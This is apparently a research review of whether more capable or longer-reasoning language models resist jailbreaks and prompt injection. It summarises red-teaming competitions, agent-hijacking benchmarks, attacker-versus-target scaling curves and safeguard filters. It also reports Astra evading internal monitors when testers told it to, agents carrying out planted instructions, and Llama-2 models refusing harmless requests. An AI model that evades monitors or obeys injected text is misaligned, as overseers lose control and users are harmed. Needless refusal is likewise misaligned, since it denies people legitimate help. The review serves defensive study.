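An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. Success correlated most strongly with scores in the social sciences and related subjects, such as psychology, health and philosophy, and less strongly with scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that jailbreaking draws on an ability to persuade. But stronger models score better in nearly every subject, so all the correlations were high, and they don't show that social knowledge makes an attacker more successful.

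### The capability gap

For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve that relates the attack success rate p to the capability gap:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = k × gap + b

gap = ln(A/(1 − A)) − ln(T/(1 − T))

Here A and T are the exam scores of the attacker and target. The gap is zero when the scores are equal and negative when the target's is higher. The constant k measures how much the attacker's skill matters, and b determines the attacker's success rate when the two are equally capable.

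Llama-3.1-8B, for example, scores 41%, and its fitted constants are k = 1.45 and b = −0.43. For an attacker that scores 62%, the gap is 0.49 − (−0.36) = 0.85. The right-hand side of the first equation is then 1.45 × 0.85 − 0.43 = 0.80, which corresponds to a success rate of 69%.

| Attacker's exam score | Gap | Predicted success against Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 19% | −1.09 | 12% |
| 41% | 0 | 39% |
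| 62% | 0.85 | 69% |

Panfilov and colleagues also found that the highest success rate any attacker achieved against each target declined gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, then fell quickly once the target was ahead. When the gap was below −3.5, roughly the gap between an attacker scoring 15% and a target scoring 85%, the success rate never exceeded 20%. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets also predicted the results for commercial reasoning models well.

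This sharp drop may not be due to capability alone. All the targets that outscored the strongest attacker were commercial models, except Qwen2.5-72B, which was ahead by one point. The commercial developers may also have given their models more or better safety training, and the study can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of greater capability.

Comparing models within one family reduces this problem. The next table uses the fitted constants for the Qwen2.5 targets to calculate the success of two attackers. One always scores 31%, and the other always has the same score as the target.

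| Qwen2.5 target | Target's exam score | Success of an attacker scoring 31% | Success of an equally capable attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 16% | 90% | 79% |
| 3 billion | 33% | 81% | 84% |
| 7 billion | 45% | 82% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 53% | 59% | 84% |
| 32 billion | 56% | 64% | 95% |
| 72 billion | 63% | 53% | 94% |

Greater capability gave limited protection against the fixed attacker. A model 144 times as large, with four times the exam score, still complied with about half the requests. Against an attacker that improved at the same rate, larger models were no safer and may have been easier to break. One would expect this if robustness depends on the attacker's progress. But the rise in the last column could have another cause, because a very small model may be unable to give a usable harmful answer even when it does not refuse.

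### Human testers and stronger models

Before releasing a model, developers usually have people try to break it. Panfilov and colleagues treated a human tester as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%, and forecast that such testers will succeed less often as models surpass them. If this forecast is right, human testers' failure to break a model will become weaker evidence that it is safe, and developers will need capable AI attackers to test it properly.

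The size of the decline depends heavily on safety training. If a future model scored 99% but otherwise behaved like Llama-3.1-8B, the human tester would succeed on about 2% of requests, compared with about 8% if it behaved like Qwen2.5-7B.

The forecast depends even more on how one defines the gap. Panfilov and colleagues also tried the log of the ratio of the two scores, ln(A/T), which fitted the existing results slightly better. Under that definition, a tester who scores 89.8% can never fall far behind, because no model can score more than 100%. The largest possible gap is −0.11, about the same as between an attacker scoring 45% and a target scoring 50%, so human testers would remain almost as effective as before. Panfilov and colleagues chose the other definition because it better distinguishes models near the top of the scale, but they had hardly any data there. It also treats an improvement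 from 98% to 99% as widening the gap as much as one from 50% to 67%, so small errors in the exam would change the gap a lot.

A general exam may not measure the skills that attackers need. People can reuse a trick that worked on one request for the next, which the four methods mostly don't do. Nasr and colleagues found that expert humans still outperform automated methods against language models. GCG has no general knowledge and would fail any exam, yet it breaks many models. In Go, the adversary that beat KataGo was a weak player. The curve therefore applies to attackers who try to outwit a model in conversation, and doesn't limit what a specialised attack can do. Stronger conversational attacks also shifted the curve, so that attackers could succeed against targets further ahead of them.

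### Weaker models still in service

The same curve predicts that deployed models will become easier to attack, because their capability stays fixed while attackers gain access to better open-weight models. If an attacker with a score of 80% used the same methods on Llama-3.1-8B, its predicted success rate would be 89%, compared with 69% for the strongest attacker in the study. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest existing systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears.

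Safety training can delay this decline. Four early Llama models were far more robust than one would expect from their exam scores. According to the fitted curves, an attacker with a score of 45% would succeed on 94% of requests against Qwen2.5-7B but on about 6% against Llama-2-7B, even though Llama-2-7B scored just 21% on the exam. The 6% figure is rough because the curve fits Llama-2-7B poorly, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

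Llama-2 models are known for refusing harmless requests as well, so some of this robustness probably came with a loss of usefulness. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may explain the robustness of the fourth model, Llama-3-8B. Later Llama models lacked this extra robustness and followed the same general trend as other developers' models.

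## Whether longer reasoning protects a model

Many recent language models become more capable when they spend longer on a question. Varying how much computation one model uses on the same task tests whether capability brings robustness more cleanly than comparing models of different sizes, because the model's training stays the same.

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on earlier steps or correct them. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes three ways to use more inference-time compute, the computation a trained system uses for one answer. A model can extend a single chain, produce several complete answers and choose one, or search through partial solutions. Research on robustness has mostly used longer chains.

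Longer reasoning might help because it gives a model the chance to recall its instructions and notice when other text conflicts with them. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains an instruction to send an email. A model that responds immediately may obey it, while one that reasons first can write down what the user wanted, note that the other instruction came from the page, and ignore it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example. A model was told to ignore a block of text containing 22 examples that all gave the answer 42. In its chain of thought, the model considered following the pattern, noted that the examples were inside the block, and multiplied 66 by 53 correctly.

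### OpenAI's experiments

Zaremba and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarially training them on the tasks. In the text experiments, they varied only how long the models reasoned. In the main tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem while the attacker controlled a block of text that the model was supposed to ignore. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add 1 to the correct answer, or multiply it by 7, so it was clear whether an attack had succeeded.

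They also varied how much effort the attacker made.

| Attack | How the attacker did more | What happened as the model reasoned longer |
|---|---|---|
| Many examples of the wrong behaviour | Longer prompts | On mathematics, success fell towards zero at any fixed prompt length |
| A language model that revises its attack after each failure | More attempts, up to 25 | Success fell on mathematics and on following clear rules, but not on harmful requests |
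| Instructions planted in a web page | More planted instructions | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Direct control of some of the number vectors the model reads | More vectors or more optimisation | Success usually fell, but enough vectors still broke the model |

The last is a white-box attack, so ordinary users of a commercial model couldn't carry it out.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break the model at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between differed little, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts. Attacks that had worked at one level transferred less often to higher levels, succeeding 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Longer reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts these testers needed, which is useful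 but leaves the model far from unbreakable.

The most important exception was harmful requests, where a language model that could keep revising its attack succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules. The attacking model often rewrote a request so that it no longer asked for anything plainly forbidden, and even people disagreed about whether the answers broke the policy. If that is right, more reasoning can't help much, because the rules don't settle the case. But an attacker who gets the information they wanted has still succeeded, whether or not the answer broke the policy. Reasoning did help against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, so a test on those alone would have missed the problem.

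Some attacks also became more successful at first as the models reasoned more. With very little reasoning, the models couldn't work out how to multiply the answer by 7, so the attack failed. With slightly more, they could follow the attacker's pattern, and they rejected it only when they reasoned for longer still.

Reasoning time isn't entirely under the defender's control, either. Zaremba and colleagues found an attack that makes a model reason less. It worked well against o1-mini and less well against o1-preview. Unusually long reasoning could also be a bad sign. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than on cases where its reasoning was of median length. Zaremba and colleagues think the model had got stuck in unproductive loops, although harder cases might cause both the long reasoning and the failures.

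These experiments come closer than most to testing whether capability alone brings robustness. They don't fully isolate the effect of capability, since the o1 models had already received safety training and may have used the extra reasoning time to apply it.

### When the attacker can see the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the length of the reasoning chain, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its limit, they made it answer at once, and if it stopped early, they prompted it to continue.

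Longer reasoning also helped these smaller models. One of them, QwQ-32B, ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest reasoning limit and about 75% at the highest. Its success rate at keeping a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. The prompts told the models what to ignore or protect, so they had a clear rule to apply as they reasoned. Longer reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, as in OpenAI's experiments.

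Wu and colleagues then examined the chains of thought, which many open models show to the user. They counted a failure whenever the chain contained the harmful content, even if the final answer did not. By this measure, longer reasoning made the models less robust. R1-Qwen-14B resisted about 90% of planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning but fewer than 20% with 16,000.

The argument behind this reversal is simple. If every step has at least a probability p of producing something harmful, whatever came before it, then over L steps

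chance of at least one bad step ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at 0.1%, the chance is about 10% after 100 steps, 63% after 1,000 and over 99% after 5,000.

The argument depends on the risk at each step staying above some minimum. If the risk started at 0.1% and kept halving because the model had recognised the attack, the total could never exceed 0.2%. The argument also doesn't apply to the final answer, since a model can make a mistake in its reasoning and correct it before answering. It does apply when a bad step can do harm before the model corrects it.

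Whether longer reasoning protects a model depends on what the attacker wants. If a model writes out a secret key while reminding itself not to reveal it, anyone who can read the reasoning has the key. Visible instructions for something dangerous are also harmful, even if the model then refuses. But an attacker who wants to change the final answer gains nothing from a mistake that the model later corrects. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this distinction. Because of it, the fall from 90% to below 20% overstates the practical danger of planted instructions.

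Hiding the reasoning reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a public competition to extract hidden reasoning from o1-preview and o1-mini, participants succeeded at least 10 times against each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Agents that act while they reason

A bad step can also do harm if the model can use tools before it finishes reasoning, because actions such as sending an email or transferring money may be impossible to undo. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling open models that they could call tools within their chain of thought. Phi-4-reasoning avoided all unsafe calls with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87% of them with 8,000. The models had no real tools, so this is weak evidence about agents in use.

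Tests on agents have given conflicting results on whether reasoning helps. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports "inconclusive" evidence, with a marginal gain for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a negligible one for o3-mini. In *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) found that turning reasoning on made most models more secure, and noted that this contradicts the earlier result. The exceptions were two of the smallest commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 nano, which became less secure. They used 210 of the strongest attacks that people had devised against seven models. They didn't adapt the attacks to each model they tested, so the gains were measured only against fixed attacks.

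Model size can't explain all of the disagreement. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, found that reasoning lowered the attack success rate for Qwen3 but raised it for Llama-3.1-Nemotron and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Nemotron model and one of the Qwen3 models both have 8 billion parameters.

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that reasoning usually made another model, Qwen-Flash, easier to attack. The table shows attack success rates for two kinds of planted instruction.

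| Agent's task | First attack, without and with reasoning | Second attack, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 12% and 16% | 40% and 53% |
| Travel | 27% and 44% | 77% and 86% |
| Messaging | 47% and 71% | 90% and 85% |
| Banking | 33% and 66% | 58% and 80% |

The paper's explanation is that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the attacker's goal but no better at spotting the attack. Zaremba and colleagues saw the same effect when a little more reasoning let a model follow the attacker's arithmetic, but in their case o1 eventually rejected the pattern.

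Refusal therefore seems to depend on what the model reasons about as well as how long it reasons. *RAPO* (2026) found that models devoted a larger share of their chain of thought to safety when they refused than when a jailbreak succeeded, and that this share fell as the attacks became more complex. This is a correlation, but it suggests how a model could use more computation without becoming safer. When a request is complicated, the extra reasoning may go to the task itself.

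To test when an agent's response to a planted instruction is determined, Jia and colleagues also replayed each task up to the point where the agent read the instruction, then ran the rest several times. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B nearly always did the same thing across runs, and 91% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between situations. With reasoning, this fell to 62%, and the share of situations with mixed outcomes rose from 7% to 28%.

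Two agents with the same attack success rate can differ in how well they withstand repeated attempts. Suppose one agent always obeys the attacker in 20% of situations and never in the rest, while another has a 20% chance of obeying in every situation. Both have an attack success rate of 20%. If the attacker repeats the same attack ten times in each situation, it still succeeds against the first agent in only 20% of situations, but it succeeds at least once against the second in about 89%. Longer reasoning could therefore lower the success rate of a single attempt while increasing how much an attacker gains by repeating it.

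Safeguards outside the model make results from commercial systems harder to interpret. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports that its attacks succeeded on GPT-5 14% of the time with minimal reasoning, 23% with low reasoning and 0% with medium. The 0% figure is weak evidence that reasoning protects the model, because the system rejected most of the inputs with an error message before the model produced any output.

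### Why a model may need some robustness first

Longer reasoning also gave limited protection when Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on photographs that other researchers had altered to fool different models. The attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling*. The paper hypothesizes that extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked input resemble what the model saw in training. If so, adversarial training would make later reasoning more useful.

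In one example, more reasoning helped a model interpret a vague description but couldn't recover information that the attack had removed. The researchers had several vision-language models, which take images as well as text, describe an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify the subject from each description alone. A model without adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude answered "redshank" with little reasoning and correctly chose "American coot" with more.

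The main experiment used three related models with different amounts of adversarial training. An attacker with full access changed an image's pixels to make a model misreport an object's shape, colour or texture. The prompt could include a correct description of the object, repeated up to five times, and an instruction to trust that text over the image. The table shows how many steps the attack needed on average when it could change each colour value by up to 64 out of 255.

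| Model | Adversarial training | Steps with no description | Steps with five repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light, on the image encoder only | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The extra text multiplied the attacker's work by about 1.2 for the first model and 2.5 for the last. When the attacker could change each value by only 16, the lightly trained model gained more, from 18.8 steps to 27.2. This fits the hypothesis because those images were closer to its training data. But repeating the correct answer in the prompt is an unusual way to use more computation, and it gives little evidence about whether a model could have worked out the answer by reasoning.

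A second experiment tested reasoning more directly, on 200 photographs that attackers had altered to fool other models. Writing out a chain of thought raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for the model without adversarial training, from 56.0% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one and from 62.0% to 73.0% for the most robust. Only the last two gains were statistically significant by the paper's standard. However, the first two gains differ by three percentage points, or six photographs, so this comparison alone is weak support for the hypothesis. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 points, which suggests that size does not substitute for that training.

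The strongest test used InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length. Thousands of tokens of reasoning added significant robustness only after the researchers had adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images. More computation increased the benefit of adversarial training, as it did for the robust image classifiers trained at different sizes.

### How far the comparison with Go holds

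Search plays roughly the same role in a Go program as a longer chain of thought does in a language model, and in both cases the benefit depends on the attack. A little search stopped the pass attack on KataGo, but even very deep search didn't stop the cyclic attack. So although many attacks on o1 became less effective as it reasoned for longer, those results give little evidence of what a stronger attacker could do.

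A fault in the system's own judgement, such as KataGo's misjudgement of rings, also limits both. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models trained on data an attacker had tampered with. An attack that made them insert advertisements succeeded about 80% of the time however long they reasoned. The success of another attack, which planted a mistaken idea, fell by 12% as reasoning grew from 512 to 2,048 tokens, but the mistake returned at 4,096 tokens and above.

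KataGo's search differs from a language model's chain of thought in ways that mostly favour Go programs. The search follows the rules of the game, so if a line of play captures the ring, the search removes those stones even if the network predicted that the ring would survive. A chain of thought has no such check unless the model can use a reliable tool. Planted text can also make a language model adopt an attacker's goal, and better reasoning may then help it carry out the attack. A Go adversary can't change KataGo's goal. KataGo also makes no move until its search is over, but an agent may act while it is still reasoning. Finally, every Go position has a correct result, so Go has no equivalent of a request that may or may not be allowed.

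Longer reasoning is most likely to make a capable model robust when the model has a clear rule to apply, perceives the input correctly, and can finish reasoning before any of its output is visible or has an effect. A developer can arrange the last condition, for example by requiring an agent to complete its checks before sending a payment. Clear rules and accurate perception usually take separate work. On this evidence, longer reasoning makes that work more effective but does not replace it.

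## Deployed systems: general capability or targeted defence

Tests of released commercial systems can show how much robustness varies between systems of similar capability and between different uses of the same system. They can't isolate the effect of capability as well as experiments on reasoning time can, because developers usually change several things at once, often including the filters around the model.

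### Expert hours to a jailbreak

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives results from the UK government's testing of leading models since 2023. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests, for every system they tested. The answers produced with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

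Some systems took much more effort to break than others. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. The attacks had similar success rates, 98% and 89%.

This comparison covers only two systems and probably overstates the difference between them. The expert broke the first with a publicly known attack, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent finding it. The second required a new attack, which others could presumably reuse quickly until the developer blocked it.

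The institute's Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, recalls that people once expected smarter models to see through jailbreaks. He credits the gains in robustness so far mainly to developers' effort and investment, such as extra safety training and separate classifiers that flag harmful exchanges.

The best evidence for his view is a comparison within one model. The institute's experts needed about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. General capability can't explain this difference, because the model was the same. Developers have put more work into preventing biological misuse, including monitoring models that cover only that subject. Some of the difference may instead arise because, as the institute notes, requests with few harmless uses are easier to block without turning away legitimate users.

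### How closely robustness follows capability

The institute also compared capability and robustness across models from six developers. It measured capability by the models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and robustness by how often they withstood attacks collected in a public competition. A linear fit between the two had an R² of 0.097.

A straight-line relation with GPQA scores accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness between these models (R² = 0.097). The correlation is about 0.31, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. More capable models tended to be more robust, but Davies points out that the gain was small compared with the 40-fold rise in expert time.

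A low R² doesn't prove that capability has little effect, because differences in how much developers spend on defence could hide a real benefit. Those differences could also make capability appear to help, if the developers with the most capable models also spend the most on defence.

### Two public competitions

The attacks in the institute's comparison came from a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, working as agents in 44 simulated settings, to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one for every forbidden behaviour on every model. Instructions hidden in material the agent read worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

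The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. Most models broke their rules in nearly every setting within 10 to 100 attempts. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability benchmarks, but was not correspondingly more robust. Two other OpenAI models, o3-mini and o4-mini, were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action without any sign of it in the reply to the user. In all, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

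The correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31, so attacks on more capable models succeeded somewhat less often. This is almost exactly as strong as the relation the UK institute found. But with only 13 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the results are compatible with a large benefit from capability, no benefit, or slight harm.

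Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training method matter more than its raw capability. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. But within the Claude 4.5 family, robustness did rise with capability. From the least capable model to the most, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus. A developer's safety training may work better on more capable models, just as adversarial training worked better on larger image classifiers, although three models from one company are weak evidence.

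Targeted work doesn't guarantee robustness either. Meta's SecAlign-70B was trained specifically to resist prompt injection, but it and three other open-weight models were generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst of all, although Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) called Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date.

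Dziemian and colleagues also tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. They suggest that attacks strong enough to overcome good safety training exploit a more basic weakness in how language models follow instructions. If so, safety training has removed many of the simpler weaknesses from the most robust models but not this one.

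### What developers report about their 2026 models

Newer models appear more robust, but most of the evidence comes from their developers. Several use a Gray Swan benchmark made up of attacks from its competitions. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card, its published report on the new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark.

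| Model | Attack succeeds within 15 attempts | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Anthropic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's figures and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two companies must have used different attacks or settings. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. In Anthropic's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so a new model generation does not always bring a large gain.

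Astra improved much more. It is also the most capable model OpenAI has released widely, but OpenAI credits the improvement to adversarial training against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, the success rate of hidden instructions fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra, an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's attacks, which people devised, the reduction was only about threefold. Better general understanding should have helped against both kinds of attack, so the larger gain against GPT-Red suggests that targeted training produced much of the improvement. The two tests also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

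Some of the improvement carried over to new attacks. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers it had kept out of training, which could adjust their approach over several turns of a conversation. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did.

Within the GPT-5.6 family, whether greater capability appears to help robustness or slightly hurt it depends on the attack. Sol, the most capable version, was the most robust on Gray Swan's benchmark. But TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the opposite order in OpenAI's tests with GPT-Red, where hidden instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

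A model can also resist one kind of attack but not another. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model complied with at most 2% of harmful chat requests, even when they included a jailbreak. But prompt injections succeeded 33% of the time on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents.

Many of these tests replay attacks that people or programs devised against other models. Adaptive attacks may succeed much more often, as they did when Nasr and colleagues broke defences with reported attack success rates near zero. Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.8 show a similar difference. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker from Gray Swan succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts when the model was working on code. The settings differ, but code was the safest of the three settings in the 2026 competition, so this is unlikely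 to explain the higher figure.

### The model and the filters around it

The 7.03% figure is for Opus 4.8 alone. It fell to 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on. Users of a commercial product interact with both the model and the safeguards, so the product can become more robust without any change to the model.

Some jailbreak tests measure the model alone, while others measure the whole deployed system. OpenAI tested Astra without the classifiers it uses in the released product. On a set of jailbreaks for cyberattack requests, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a gain in the model itself, though it could come from better training, greater capability or both. The UK institute's expert hours measure the whole system, including any filters the expert had to get past.

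Filters offer little protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone running the model can switch them off. The institute's experts needed about 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one. Attackers with few resources can also remove an open-weight model's refusal training, so that training offers little protection either.

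Greater capability can even weaken the outer layer. The institute gives the example of an attacker who talks to a model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. In a related case, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. Those monitors look for misbehaviour by the model itself, but the same problem could arise with any monitor less capable than the model it watches.

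Robustness also varies greatly with the task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Anthropic reports much better results for its newest browser agent. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

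### One attempt and five hundred

A low success rate per attempt doesn't mean that a system is safe from a persistent attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^500 = 1 − 0.995^500 ≈ 0.92

An attacker who can send 500 emails to an agent would therefore have a 92% chance of success. Against a model with an attack success rate of 8.5%, the attacker would need only about 28 emails for the same chance. The more robust model requires about 18 times as many emails, but sending 500 emails costs very little.

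Real attempts are not independent, and measured rates rise more slowly than this formula predicts. The table uses results from Anthropic's tests, including the Opus 4.5 figures in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
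| The same | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Participants in the 2026 competition made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Uneven effort across scenarios may explain part of the shortfall, but the model was probably close to unbreakable for these participants in some scenarios and fairly easy to break in others.

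Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on the same model again. So an attacker who has succeeded once may have a 50% or higher chance of succeeding again with the same attack, rather than 0.5%. Attackers also showed little sign of running out of ideas during the competition, since successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

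These odds overstate the danger to most users in one respect, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real attacker often lacks. But a widely used agent may read thousands of outside documents a day, and an attacker needs only one of them to work.

### Capable models as defenders

Greater capability may still improve robustness indirectly, because developers can use capable models to build defences. Many filters are AI models, and a better one should recognise more of the disguised requests. In the institute's example of an unfamiliar language or code, a developer could use a monitor that understands it, although running a stronger monitor on every conversation takes more computation.

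Capable models can also search for weaknesses before attackers find them. OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, then used its attacks to train Astra. For GPT-5.6, the company used intensive automated testing to find universal jailbreaks and extend its filters to cover them. In the Go experiments, finding new attacks took far more computation than training against them, so a more efficient attacker could remove the main obstacle to this kind of defence. The experiments on the capability gap between attacking and target models also suggest that stronger models make better testers.

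This is a good reply to the claim that capability has nothing to do with robustness. But it doesn't show that a more capable model is robust without further work, since the developer still has to build the filter, run the tests and retrain the model. It also doesn't settle whether testers like GPT-Red find the attacks that matter most. Astra's smaller gain against Gray Swan's attacks suggests that people still find some attacks that GPT-Red misses.

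Attackers can use capable models too. Davies says that whenever defenders have made progress, his team has responded with more sophisticated attacks, and he expects this to continue. Developers do have a head start with their own newest models. According to the institute's report, the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025, so the head start might last roughly that long.

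## How the relation can be studied systematically

Studies of games, image classifiers and language models have used different attacks, budgets and measures, so their results are hard to combine. After failing to make KataGo robust, Tseng and colleagues recommended systematic evaluations of how robustness changes as capability rises in other domains, especially those where frontier models, the most capable of their time, are starting to surpass people.

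Wang and colleagues had earlier suggested working out scaling laws for adversarial training, after seeing that attacks on KataGo took more computation once it had trained on ring positions. A scaling law is a formula fitted to results at several scales. Here, it would relate the computation used for adversarial training to the computation an attacker then needs. Howe and colleagues later measured this relation for language models of modest size. Go still has only a few results, from attacks too different to fit on one curve.

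### Why Go can't settle the question

Tseng and colleagues consider Go a favourable domain for robustness, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the programs are far stronger than people. They infer that robustness will be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Both could be right, since Go may be easy to defend in some ways and hard in others, but studying Go alone can't establish which of these matter in other domains.

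Comparing Go programs also can't separate the effects of capability from those of self-play, or show how well a model decides what to refuse.

### Newer models differ in more than capability

The alternative of testing many language models and plotting robustness against capability can mislead, as the following invented data show. Robustness here is the share of attacks a model withstands.

| Invented model | Year | Capability score | Adversarial training examples | Robustness |
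|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 40 | 0 | 20% |
| B | 2023 | 50 | 0 | 20% |
| C | 2024 | 60 | 10,000 | 50% |
| D | 2024 | 70 | 10,000 | 50% |
| E | 2025 | 80 | 20,000 | 80% |
| F | 2025 | 90 | 20,000 | 80% |

The correlation between capability and robustness is 0.96, but capability has no effect on robustness. Models with the same amount of adversarial training are equally robust, even though their capability scores differ by ten points. A straight line fitted to the data predicts that a model with a capability score of 100 would withstand 98% of attacks, but it would withstand 20% if its developer had skipped adversarial training.

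The problem is visible in the pairs only because the table lists the amount of adversarial training, which outsiders often don't know for commercial models. If there had been only one model per year, capability and adversarial training would have risen together, and no calculation could have separated their effects.

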